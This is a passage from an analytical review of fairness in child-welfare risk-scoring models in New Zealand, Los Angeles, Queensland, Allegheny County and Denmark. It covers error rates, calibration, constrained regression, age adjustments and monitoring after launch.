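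The AUC for Māori children did not differ significantly from the AUC for all other children (p = 0.27), which Barmomanesh takes as a sign that the models rank Māori children fairly. But the comparison group combines Pacific children, whom the models rank least accurately, with European and other children, whom they rank most accurately, so the test could not have found the small gap between Māori children and the European and other group. With LASSO, the AUC for Māori children was 0.023 lower than for that group. The published intervals imply a 95% interval of about 0.005 to 0.040 for the gap, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

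### The top tenth in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County gives closer supervision to investigations with scores in the top tenth, so a test at that threshold covers the families whom the score affects. Among these high-scoring referrals, removal rates were similar for Black, Hispanic and White children. The model therefore met two common standards of fairness, calibration and predictive parity, which means equal positive predictive values. It failed the third, error rate balance, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates:

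| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical removal rate (%) | 22 | 16 | 15 |
| True positive rate (%) | 49.6 | 41.6 | 45.1 |
| False positive rate (%) | 5.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

Among children who stayed at home, Black children were about twice as likely as White children to score in the top tenth. The model missed 58.4% of removals among Hispanic children, the largest share of any group.

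Different removal rates account for a little over half of the gap in false positive rates between Black and White children. If the model had the same true positive rate and positive predictive value for Black children as for White children, the higher removal rate alone would raise the false positive rate from 2.6% to about 4.2%. About a third of the remaining gap arises because the model flagged a larger share of the Black children who entered care than of the White children who did. The other two-thirds arises because its flags were correct slightly less often for Black children (72%, against 75% for White children).

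These calculations assume that the historical removal rates apply to the children in the test. On that assumption, 72% to 75% of flagged children in each group entered care. This is well above the 56.9% that Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues reported for the top tenth in 2026, so the two analyses probably covered different years or cases.

The harm from a false positive depends on what the agency does with the flag. In Los Angeles, a flag only adds supervision to an investigation already under way. For a family whose child was safe, that is a much smaller burden than an investigation that would not otherwise have happened, though the extra scrutiny could still reveal grounds for removing the child.

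### A points-based form in Queensland

The same problems can arise without machine learning. For the Family Risk Assessment, part of the Structured Decision Making system, a caseworker ticks items on a form and adds up points on separate scales for abuse and neglect. The family gets the higher of the two ratings. In Queensland, a high rating led to a recommendation to intervene, which caseworkers could disagree with.

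Earlier American evaluations, by people affiliated with the form's developer, found that Black and White children with the same rating had similar rates of later substantiated maltreatment. In *An evaluation of the racial equity of the actuarial Family risk assessment*, Jenkins and Tilbury (2024) independently tested the form on 17,851 Queensland children whom the department investigated in 2018. They measured whether each child was investigated again within 12 months.

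| | Indigenous | Non-Indigenous |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 6,276 | 11,575 |
| Investigated again (%) | 28.0 | 20.5 |
| Form recommended intervention (%) | 52.3 | 33.6 |
| True positive rate (%) | 61.0 | 41.0 |
| False positive rate (%) | 48.9 | 31.7 |
| Positive predictive value (%) | 32.7 | 25.0 |
| Caseworker opened a case (%) | 22.4 | 16.5 |

The form recommended intervention for almost half of the Indigenous children who had no further investigation. It also missed 59% of the non-Indigenous children who had a further investigation.

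Much of this comes from the form's items. Of the 28 items, 21 were significantly more common among Indigenous children, and most were more closely associated with Indigenous status than with a further investigation. For example, 62% of Indigenous children had at least two earlier investigations, compared with 43% of other children. Jenkins and Tilbury conclude that the form discriminated indirectly by relying on factors correlated with ethnicity.

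The items on the form still explained less than half of the difference in outcomes. Indigenous children had further investigations at 1.43 times the rate of other children, and at 1.24 times the rate after the researchers controlled for all the items. The remaining difference could come from needs that the form didn't cover or from closer surveillance.

Jenkins and Tilbury also conclude, on weaker grounds, that the form was less accurate for Indigenous children, since its recommendations were correct for 53.9% of them and 62.7% of the others. A form that never recommended intervention would have been correct for 72% of Indigenous children and 79% of the others, so most of the gap follows from the different base rates. Treating the recommendation as a two-level score gives an AUC of 0.56 for Indigenous children and 0.55 for the others, which means that in both groups the form barely distinguished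 the children who would be investigated again from those who would not. Because it recommended intervention much more often for Indigenous families, they were affected by more of its mistakes.

Positive predictive value alone could support the opposite conclusion. Recommendations to intervene were correct more often for Indigenous children, which might suggest that the form recommended intervention too rarely for them. Jenkins and Tilbury reject such comparisons when base rates differ and compare true and false positive rates instead. Those rates also shift with the base rate unless some other measure changes, so neither comparison shows by itself whether the form was fair.

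The department told caseworkers to apply a "cultural lens" to the form, taking account of colonization, disadvantage and different ways of raising children. When the form recommended intervention, caseworkers opened a case for only 37% of Indigenous children and 39% of the others. When it recommended closing the case, they opened one anyway for 6.3% of Indigenous children and 5.2% of the others. Their discretion therefore reduced interventions in both groups without favouring Indigenous families.

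### Allegheny County before and after the tool

The tests so far compare scores with later records, so they can't show whether introducing a score makes an agency's decisions more or less equal. That depends on how staff made decisions before and how they respond to the score. An Associated Press (2022) review raised the concern that such tools could reinforce racial disparities, and Rittenhouse and colleagues say similar worries helped end Oregon's hotline tool and a plan for one in California.

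Rittenhouse and colleagues tested this in Allegheny County. Two of the three authors, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, have a stake in the result because the county hired them to build the tool and they still work with the county on other projects. Both also disclose interests in a data analytics consultancy.

The study covers 79,725 referrals from January 2010 to September 2019 in which staff could choose whether to investigate. It counts a referral as Black if at least one child on it is Black, and as White if it includes a White child and no Black child. The basic method, called difference-in-differences, compares how the two groups' investigation rates changed after August 2016:

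change in gap = change for Black referrals − change for White referrals

Before the tool was introduced, staff investigated referrals of Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than referrals of White children. Afterwards, the rate fell by 4.0 points for Black children and 0.7 points for White children, narrowing the gap by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among referrals with similar allegations, reporters, ages and risk scores, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and narrowed by 3.1 points. The researchers calculated risk scores retrospectively for the years before the tool.

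The gap shrank most among referrals scoring 18 to 20, by 6.0 points, or 65%. The software preselects an investigation for most of these referrals. The gap also varied less among the 29 screeners who handled at least 20 referrals both before and after the change, as it should with a common default. Across all scores, the gap fell sharply in the year the tool was introduced and then rebounded, but the improvement lasted among the highest scores.

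The method assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. But another concurrent effort to reduce disparities, or a change in drug use that affected White families more, could also have narrowed it. For removals, the researchers could check this against the referrals that state law requires the county to investigate, where the score plays no part. They subtracted the change in the racial gap among those referrals from the change among the rest.

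| Removal within three months | Gap before (points) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple before-and-after comparison, 2010–2019 | 3.7 | −1.9 |
| With mandatory investigations as a control, 2015–2019 | 3.5 | −1.7 |

The estimates are close, but the one with a control group has a 95% interval of about −3.5 to +0.1, so it is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. It also uses only about a year and a half of data from before the tool was introduced, because the county had deleted older records of mandatory investigations.

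A smaller gap could be harmful if it came from ignoring Black children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore estimated the gap between children with the same potential for maltreatment, measured by whether a child would enter care within six months if left at home. This gap fell from roughly 9–10 points to 6–7. These figures are ranges that depend on assumptions about the children who were removed, because an agency cannot observe what would have happened to them at home.

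They also counted two kinds of mistake, as shares of all referrals. Missed cases, where staff closed the referral and a child entered care within six months, fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for White referrals and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black ones. Unneeded investigations, where no child was removed in the next six months, fell from 37.0% to 35.6% for White referrals and from 42.8% to 41.2% for Black ones. Simply investigating fewer families would reduce unneeded investigations but tend to increase missed cases, so a fall in both is encouraging.

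The fall in missed cases may reflect fewer removals overall rather than better screening, though. Removals within three months followed 5.4% of referrals over the whole period but 4.7% from 2015 onwards. Mandatory referrals can't serve as a control, because staff investigate all of them.

Two other studies support the finding that disparities did not grow. In an evaluation commissioned by the county, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the tool reduced racial disparities in who was investigated but may have increased disparities in accuracy. Grimon and Mills ran a stronger test elsewhere by randomizing staff access to a risk score. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access reduced both hospital admissions for child injuries and racial disparities in contact with the agency. Only 4% of the children involved there were Black, so the result is weak evidence about a county where half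 of the referrals concern a Black child.

### The score alone and the score with staff

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about the same tool. Using data on 39,429 children, they compared the decisions staff made when they could see the score with a hypothetical policy based on the score alone. That policy would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and White children, whereas the actual gap was 9 points. In their account, staff reduced a disparity that the algorithm would have created.

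The studies differ mainly in what they compare the county's practice with:

| Who decides | Gap in investigation rates (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 10.9 | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 20 | Cheng and colleagues |
| Staff with the tool | 7.6 | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
| Staff with the tool | 9 | Cheng and colleagues |

The two figures for staff with the tool cover different years and count cases differently, but both are lower than the figure for staff before the tool was introduced. Cheng and colleagues report that decisions with the tool were somewhat less unequal than earlier decisions by staff alone. Because the county has never let the score decide by itself, their 20-point figure is a warning about what full automation would do rather than an estimate of the tool's actual effect.

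Researchers also disagree about what narrowed the gap between Black and White families, which is harder to resolve. Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the default, which makes staff follow high scores more closely, while Cheng and colleagues credit staff for departing from the scores. Both can be right because there are two gaps. Before the tool, staff investigated Black families more often than White families with the same score, and a default for high scores reduces that difference. But Black families also have high scores more often, and strictly following the scores would carry all of that difference into investigations. Staff can reduce this second gap by departing from the scores.

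Staff told Cheng and colleagues that they looked at the whole situation and allowed for the algorithm's limits. A post with the same title by GroupLens (2022), a research group at the University of Minnesota, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, and considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant. If the police treat groups unequally, discounting old criminal records would remove some of the effect of that.

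Jenkins and Tilbury doubt that this discretion made decisions fairer. They point out that when staff disagreed with the tool, they were more likely to investigate Black children it rated low and to close cases about White children it rated high. The decisions were also less accurate for both groups.

Staff can be harder on Black families than on White families and still narrow the gap in investigation rates. Suppose a score flags 70% of Black families and 50% of White families for investigation. Staff close 40% of the flagged Black cases and 45% of the flagged White cases, and they investigate 30% of the unflagged Black cases and 25% of the unflagged White cases. They are harder on Black families at both steps, but they investigate 51% of Black families and 40% of White families, so the gap falls from 20 points to 11. Frequent disagreement with a score brings the two rates closer together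 even if staff are biased, so a narrower gap isn't proof of good judgement.

Cheng and colleagues respond to the point about accuracy by arguing that staff and the tool are not trying to predict the same thing. The tool's first version predicted whether a child would be removed from home or referred again within two years, while a screener wants to know whether the child needs help now. A worker who correctly sends help to a hungry child will count as wrong if the child never enters care.

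Staff turnover may also change how closely a hotline follows the scores. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than colleagues who had made these decisions before the tool existed. It found no evidence that the effect of experience differed by the child's race. But if Black families have higher scores on average, replacing experienced staff with new staff who follow the scores more closely could move a hotline towards the wider gap that Cheng and colleagues calculated, even if the model stayed the same.

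## Correcting a difference that the tests have found

An agency that finds a gap between groups can change the records, the outcome the model predicts, the scores, the threshold or the rules for using the model, or it can decide not to use the model. The right choice depends on what caused the gap. For example, a lower threshold for infants brings more of them to a caseworker's attention, but it doesn't help the caseworker tell which infants are in danger if their records contain nothing that distinguishes them.

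### Matching the remedy to the cause

| What the tests show | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Low AUC in one group, which rises with new records | Missing predictors | Link those records |
| Low AUC in one group, which rises with a more flexible model | Weights that suit other groups | Age interactions or a separate model |
| Scores that match the recorded outcome but not injuries or other outside signs of harm | A misleading outcome | Train on another outcome |
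| Predicted risk too high or too low in one group | Poor calibration | Recalibrate that group's scores |
| Good calibration but unequal error rates | Usually different base rates | Group thresholds, or no change |

Sometimes the records exist but contain errors, which adjusting a threshold does not correct. In Illinois, two young children died within a month of each other, and the Rapid Safety Feedback model had not classed either as high risk. State officials traced the predictions to errors in the data.

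If the outcome a model predicts is misleading, its developers need to choose a new one. Allegheny County stopped predicting further referrals for two reasons, according to Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis (2023) in *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand*. Children in custody disputes got high scores because relatives kept calling about the same issue, and Black children got high scores partly because of bias in who was referred in the first place. The Danish developers made a similar change when they dropped preventive measures from the outcome of Decision Support. Hansen and colleagues had another objection to including these measures. Poorer municipalities provide more of them (a rank correlation of 0.48), while wealthier families can buy the same help privately and leave no record. The correlation is only suggestive because it describes municipalities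 rather than families.

Recalibration keeps the model and adjusts its scores for one group. Suppose that of the newborns with a predicted risk of 4%, 8% enter care. The odds are 0.04 / 0.96 = 0.042 for the prediction and 0.08 / 0.92 = 0.087 for the actual rate. If the error is similar at other scores, the developer can multiply every newborn's odds by 0.087 / 0.042:

new odds = 2.1 × old odds

A predicted risk of 4% then becomes 8%, and 10% becomes 19%. The newborns stay in the same order, so the AUC among them doesn't change, but they all move up the agency's list relative to older children. The developer should estimate the multiplier on one set of cases and check it on another. The developer should also rule out that services prevented the outcome in that group, as Coston and colleagues found in Allegheny County. Recalibrating to a misleading outcome can do harm. If caseworkers overlook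 half the newborns in danger, the adjusted scores will reflect only the half they noticed.

Developers can correct a difference by changing the data before training, the algorithm during training or the scores afterwards. Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis doubt that changing the training data suits child welfare, because altered records may conflict with the European Union's requirement that personal data be accurate. Deleting every predictor correlated with ethnicity discards useful information, and combinations of the remaining predictors can still reproduce the difference. Changing the algorithm or the scores leaves the records unchanged, but someone still has to decide which children should get more attention and which less.

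### Two ages and 400 investigations

Suppose an agency receives referrals about 1,000 infants and 1,000 teenagers and can investigate 400 of these children. A perfectly calibrated model sorts them into four levels of risk:

| Predicted risk | Infants | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 300 |
| 20% | 200 | 300 |
| 5% | 400 | 400 |
| 0% | 300 | 0 |

In total, 100 infants and 200 teenagers will have the outcome. The agency could use one threshold for everyone, set a threshold for each age group so that the true positive rates match, or investigate the riskiest fifth of each age group. In the table, "found" means the agency investigates a child who will have the outcome.

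| Rule | Infants investigated | Infants found | Teenagers investigated | Teenagers found | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common threshold | 100 | 40 | 300 | 120 | 160 |
| Equal true positive rates | 150 | 50 | 250 | 100 | 150 |
| Ranking within each age | 200 | 60 | 200 | 80 | 140 |

The agency finds the most children with the common threshold, but the true positive rate is then 40% for infants and 60% for teenagers. Equalizing the true positive rates brings both to 50%. Ranking children within each age group reverses the original gap, giving 60% for infants and 40% for teenagers.

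For every 50 investigations that the agency moves from teenagers to infants, it finds ten more infants who will have the outcome and misses twenty more teenagers who will, because the infants who gain an investigation have a 20% risk and the teenagers who lose one have a 40% risk. More families of infants and fewer families of teenagers also face mistaken investigations. Under the common threshold, the agency investigates 60 infants and 180 teenagers who will not have the outcome. With ranking inside each age, it investigates 140 such infants and 120 such teenagers.

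The common threshold finds more harmed children than the other two rules only if the outcome measures harm about equally well at both ages. Suppose the agency's records capture every harmed teenager but only half of the harmed infants. The infants' real risks are then double their scores, and all three rules find 200 harmed children. If the records capture only 40% of the harmed infants, ranking within each age finds 230 harmed children and the common threshold finds 220.

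An agency could also give infants priority for a reason unrelated to errors in the records. In this example, it should rank children within each age if it considers missing an infant more than twice as serious as missing a teenager, perhaps because infants are more likely to die. The agency should state openly that this is a judgement about priorities, rather than describe it as a correction to the model.

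### Age-neutralised scores in Denmark

Villumsen and colleagues describe how the Danish developers ranked children within each age. The model predicts each child's risk of removal. The developers then divide the children of each age into ten equal groups by predicted risk and score the groups from 1 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest). A six-year-old with a predicted risk of 4% might be in the top tenth of six-year-olds and score 10, while a fifteen-year-old with the same prediction might score 5.

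Rosholm and colleagues reached the same conclusions with the age-neutralised scores as with the ordinary ones. This suggests that age alone doesn't explain why children with high scores later had more illness, crime and other trouble.

Even so, many individual scores must have changed. Under the ordinary deciles, ages with many removals can take more than their share of the top scores, whereas the age-neutralised deciles give a score of 10 to exactly a tenth of each age. This adjustment would have raised many newborns' scores in the first version of Decision Support, whose formula gave newborns the lowest scores. But the later model predicts removal, which is common just after birth, so the adjustment probably lowers the scores of many newborns, as well as those of teenagers. A developer who wants to protect babies from falsely low scores should check whether the adjustment raises or lowers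 their scores.

If risk truly differs by age, the adjusted score hides the difference. Suppose that 6% of six-year-olds with a score of 10 enter care, compared with 25% of fifteen-year-olds with the same score. Staff would see a 10 for both groups. A child's score can also drop on a birthday, even if nothing at home has changed, because a prediction in the top tenth for thirteen-year-olds might not be in the top tenth for fourteen-year-olds.

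Villumsen and colleagues say that removing the age differences, and leaving out sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic status, means that children with the same score have the same placement rate in every group, as calibration requires. But if placement rates differ by age, giving every age the same spread of scores all but guarantees that children of different ages with the same score will have different placement rates.

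The better argument for ranking children within each age is that real maltreatment may not follow the age pattern of removals. But this ranking assumes that referred children of every age are equally likely to be in danger, which could also be wrong. If hospitals refer only babies they are seriously worried about, a baby with a score of 1 might be in more danger than a ten-year-old with a score of 6. Nobody can say which assumption is closer to the truth without a measure of harm that comes from outside the agency. Staff would lose less information if the software showed both the predicted risk and the child's rank among children of the same age.

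### Leaving out ethnicity and sex

Leaving out ethnicity and sex, as Danish law would require, guarantees that two children whose other records are identical get the same score. It doesn't make the groups' average scores or error rates equal, because other predictors, such as a family's postcode, carry much of the same information. The Danish team also removed the number of times a family had moved into or out of the country, because this could be closely related to ethnicity.

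Differences persisted in a New Zealand model that left out ethnicity. Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis cite earlier research in which Māori children made up 69% of those with the top 5% of scores but 61% of those with known maltreatment by age two. They take this as a sign that the model identified too many Māori children as high risk, but even a perfectly calibrated model could produce this gap if Māori children made up a larger share of the most serious cases than of all cases.

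Leaving group membership out of a model's predictors can also make calibration worse. In the Dutch model from age two, boys entered youth care at 1.78 times the rate of otherwise similar girls. Suppose that equal numbers of boys and girls have identical records and that 10% of these children overall enter youth care. At that ratio, the rates are about 12.8% for boys and 7.2% for girls. A model that leaves out sex predicts 10% for all of them, which understates the risk for boys and overstates it for girls, but adding sex as a predictor can correct both errors.

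Socioeconomic status shows the same problem in the Danish data. Villumsen and colleagues found that children from better-off families were much less likely to enter care than other children with the same score. They left socioeconomic status out for that reason, and they checked that children who differed only in this respect got identical scores. But identical scores with different placement rates are exactly what poor calibration means. Two explanations are possible:

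- Caseworkers treated better-off families more leniently, in which case the records understate the danger to their children.
- Those families had relatives and money that made it safer for the child to stay at home, in which case the scores overstate the danger.

Under the first explanation, leaving socioeconomic status out is a reasonable way to avoid copying caseworkers' leniency, and the poorer calibration is acceptable. Under the second, the model ignores a factor that really protects children. The same reasoning applies to ethnicity when one group attracts more official attention than another.

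Adding ethnicity and sex made little difference to the Danish results, but Rosholm and colleagues don't report whether it changed calibration within each group. An agency that leaves ethnicity out of the predictors still needs to keep the ethnicity data to measure the differences that remain between ethnic groups.

### Constraining a New Zealand model

Barmomanesh took the opposite approach, keeping ethnicity in the model and changing how the model learns. The uncorrected models wrongly flagged Māori children about twice as often as other children. The thesis therefore limits how far three rates can differ between the groups. It counts a child as flagged if the predicted risk is at least 50%, and defines:

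R₁ = share of Māori children flagged / share of other children flagged

R₂ = true positive rate for Māori children / true positive rate for other children

R₃ = false positive rate for Māori children / false positive rate for other children

Ordinary logistic regression chooses the weights β that make the following loss as small as possible, where n is the number of children, yᵢ is 1 if child i had the outcome and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the child's predicted risk:

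L(β) = −(1/n) × Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

The constrained version minimizes L(β) subject to

δ ≤ R₁ ≤ 1/δ, δ ≤ R₂ ≤ 1/δ and δ ≤ R₃ ≤ 1/δ, with δ = 0.8

Each rate for one group must therefore be at least 80% of the same rate for the other group. The 80% figure comes from a guideline in anti-discrimination law about selection rates, such as those in hiring. It fits child protection less well, because an investigation can help a child who is in danger, but it can also distress a family whose child is safe.

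To balance fairness against accuracy, the thesis also sets out a loss with penalties:

L(β) + λ₁(R₁ − δ)² + λ₂[(R₂ − δ)² + (R₃ − δ)²]

Barmomanesh tried values of λ₁ and λ₂ between 0 and 0.1 and chose 0.03 and 0.06. As written, the penalties are smallest when the Māori rate is 80% of the other rate, not when the two are equal. A developer who copies the method should instead measure how far the ratio of the two rates is from 1.

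On the 16,233 held-out children, the results were:

| | Māori, before | Māori, after | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (%) | 77.1 | 69.0 | 48.2 | 58.6 |
| True positive rate (%) | 85.7 | 79.0 | 63.9 | 73.7 |
| False positive rate (%) | 62.0 | 51.6 | 31.8 | 43.0 |
| Positive predictive value (%) | 70.8 | 72.9 | 67.7 | 64.1 |
| AUC | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.714 | 0.712 |

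The gap in false positive rates shrank from 30 percentage points to 9, and the ratio of the lower rate to the higher rose from 51% to 83%. A simpler version that constrained only the share of children flagged brought the ratio to 77%, just short of the target.

The overall cost in accuracy was small. The AUC for all children fell from 0.719 to 0.712, and the share of children whom the model classified correctly fell from 67.3% to 66.8%, or about 84 children. But the small total conceals a large exchange of errors between the groups. The published rates imply roughly these changes:

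| | Māori children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged | 350 fewer | 390 more |
| Missed | 390 more | 350 fewer |

Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the records measure danger equally well in both groups. If they do, the constrained model overlooks more Māori children who need help. If closer surveillance has inflated the recorded risk for Māori children, some of the children in the 390 extra missed cases were not in danger, and the correction removes part of an old injustice. The thesis has no measure of harm from outside the agency that could show which is true.

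Calibration between the groups got worse. In the thesis's charts, outcome rates for Māori children and other children with the same score differed more than before. The gap between the groups' positive predictive values also grew, from 3 percentage points to 9. A flagged Māori child now had a 73% chance of the outcome, compared with 64% for other flagged children, so the model in effect applied a higher standard of evidence to flagging Māori children.

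The AUC within each group barely changed, which suggests that the constraints mostly lowered Māori children's scores and raised everyone else's without reordering the children within either group. An agency could probably get a similar result by using the original model with a different threshold for each group. Separate thresholds would be easier to explain to the public but also easier to challenge in court.

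Constraints can affect a group that they don't treat separately, such as Pacific children, whom the thesis counted as "other" unless they were also Māori. Their true positive rate rose from 67% to 77%, but their false positive rate rose from 44% to 56%. Barmomanesh concludes that the constraints did not harm them, partly because social workers' false positive rate for Pacific children was slightly higher, at 58%. But the constrained model would have wrongly flagged about 95 more of the 1,806 Pacific children than the unconstrained model, and overall accuracy for the group stayed at 62%.

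The thesis reports that the constraints improved calibration by age and sex. In the original model, among children with low scores, boys had the outcome slightly more often than girls with the same score, and children under five had it less often than older children. The constraints brought these rates closer together, except among the oldest children. The constraints do not refer to age or sex, so the improvement was a side effect and might not occur in other data. The thesis shows the improvement only in charts and gives no true or false positive rates by age, so it is unclear whether the constrained model missed more infants or wrongly flagged more teenagers.

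### Age rules outside the model

An agency can also leave the scores as they are and limit what staff may do with them. Under Allegheny County's 2024 rules, for example, the high-risk label requires a child under 16, and the low-risk label requires every child to be at least seven.

According to Allegheny County DHS, before the county had a model, staff already could not close a general protective services report involving a child of six or under until someone had visited the home, because most deaths and critical injuries from maltreatment occur at those ages. When the tool came into use, the county lowered that age limit to three. It also began to require a visit when a family had its fourth referral within two years without an investigation, or when a child was schooled at home or online. Older children schooled this way, like babies, have no teacher who sees them every day.

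These rules don't improve the ranking of infants, and they send staff to many homes where the child is safe. But they work even when the score is wrong, so a baby whose file is nearly empty gets a visit whatever the model predicts. The 2024 condition on the low-risk label is weaker, because it only removes a default, and staff can still close the referral.

### Deciding not to deploy

Some gaps cannot be adequately corrected. Hansen and colleagues urge local governments not to use Decision Support, or any tool designed and validated in a similar way, mainly because of how Decision Support treats age. The advice is sound for that version of Decision Support, because correcting its single weight on age would have meant building a new model.

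The case against deployment is less clear when a model has flaws but current practice has them too. Barmomanesh compared the constrained model with social workers' actual decisions about the same children:

| | Social workers | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Sent for further assessment (%) | 53 | 64 |
| True positive rate (%) | 62 | 77 |
| False positive rate (%) | 42 | 47 |
| Correct decisions (%) | 60 | 67 |

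The model's apparent advantage may come partly from sending more children for assessment, which would raise the true positive rate of almost any method. About 58% of the children had the outcome, so sending every child would have been correct for 58%, nearly as many as the social workers got right. A fairer test would set the model to select 53% of children, as the social workers did. The table also compares social workers with a model acting alone. In practice, an agency would give the score to staff, who might ignore it or follow it only when it confirmed their own view.

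An agency should not use a model if the agency can't find an outcome that reflects harm reasonably well in every group, or if a group the score will affect is too small to test. It also shouldn't use a model that finds no more children in danger than staff already find with the same number of investigations. The decision can differ between groups of children. If a model has good results for ages 5 to 12 but poor results for infants, the agency could score only the older children and keep home visits for the infants.

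### Monitoring after launch

A correction may weaken when the model is applied to later cases. Barmomanesh tested the constrained model again on 53,997 children from the 2018 cohort, a year after the cohort used for training. The AUC was 0.703, and all three ratios still met the 80% target. But the ratio of the lower false positive rate to the higher one had fallen from 83% to 80.4%, so close to the target that the true ratio could be on either side of it.

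Some measures are available immediately. Each month, an agency can track the number of referrals in each age band and ethnic group, the share with little on file, the spread of scores, and how often staff override the defaults. A sudden rise in low scores among infants might mean that a hospital's data feed has failed. The staff who run the model should also record which version produced each score. Villumsen and colleagues point out that their model doesn't learn while in use, so anyone with the same version and inputs can reproduce a past score exactly.

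Error rates take longer to check because a model that predicts removal within two years can't be fully tested until two years after launch. The agency should then repeat the tests of ranking, calibration and error rates that it ran for each group before launch. It should also compare scores with injuries treated in hospital, because the scores may by then have influenced some removals.

Whether a calibration gap calls for action depends on the number of children in the group. Suppose a model gives 2,000 referred newborns an average risk of 5%, so the agency expects 100 removals. Chance alone would usually produce between about 81 and 119. If 140 newborns enter care, the developer should look for the cause and probably recalibrate. In a group of 200 with the same average risk, the expected number is 10 and the usual range is 4 to 16, so 15 removals would be no reason to change the model.

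If the AUC within a group has fallen, recalibration won't help, and the developer has to retrain the model or find better predictors. After any of these changes, the developer needs to repeat all the group tests, because an adjustment for newborns, for example, changes how they rank relative to everyone else.

Rosholm and colleagues recommend recalibrating a model regularly, and using it very cautiously or not at all during a shock such as the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mix of referrals is likely to change. An agency should also stop using scores at once if it finds they are being calculated from faulty data.

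The clearest reason to stop using the model for a group is that children in it with low scores suffer serious injuries as often as those with high scores. The score then gives staff no useful information, and a low one could lead them to close a case they would otherwise have investigated. Deaths are too rare in most counties to show this, so the agency should use injuries treated in hospital and decide before launch how many cases it needs. If even one child dies after a low score, the agency should immediately review the file and the data behind the score. If the problem is confined to infants, the agency can withdraw their scores and keep using the model for older children while the developer looks for the cause.
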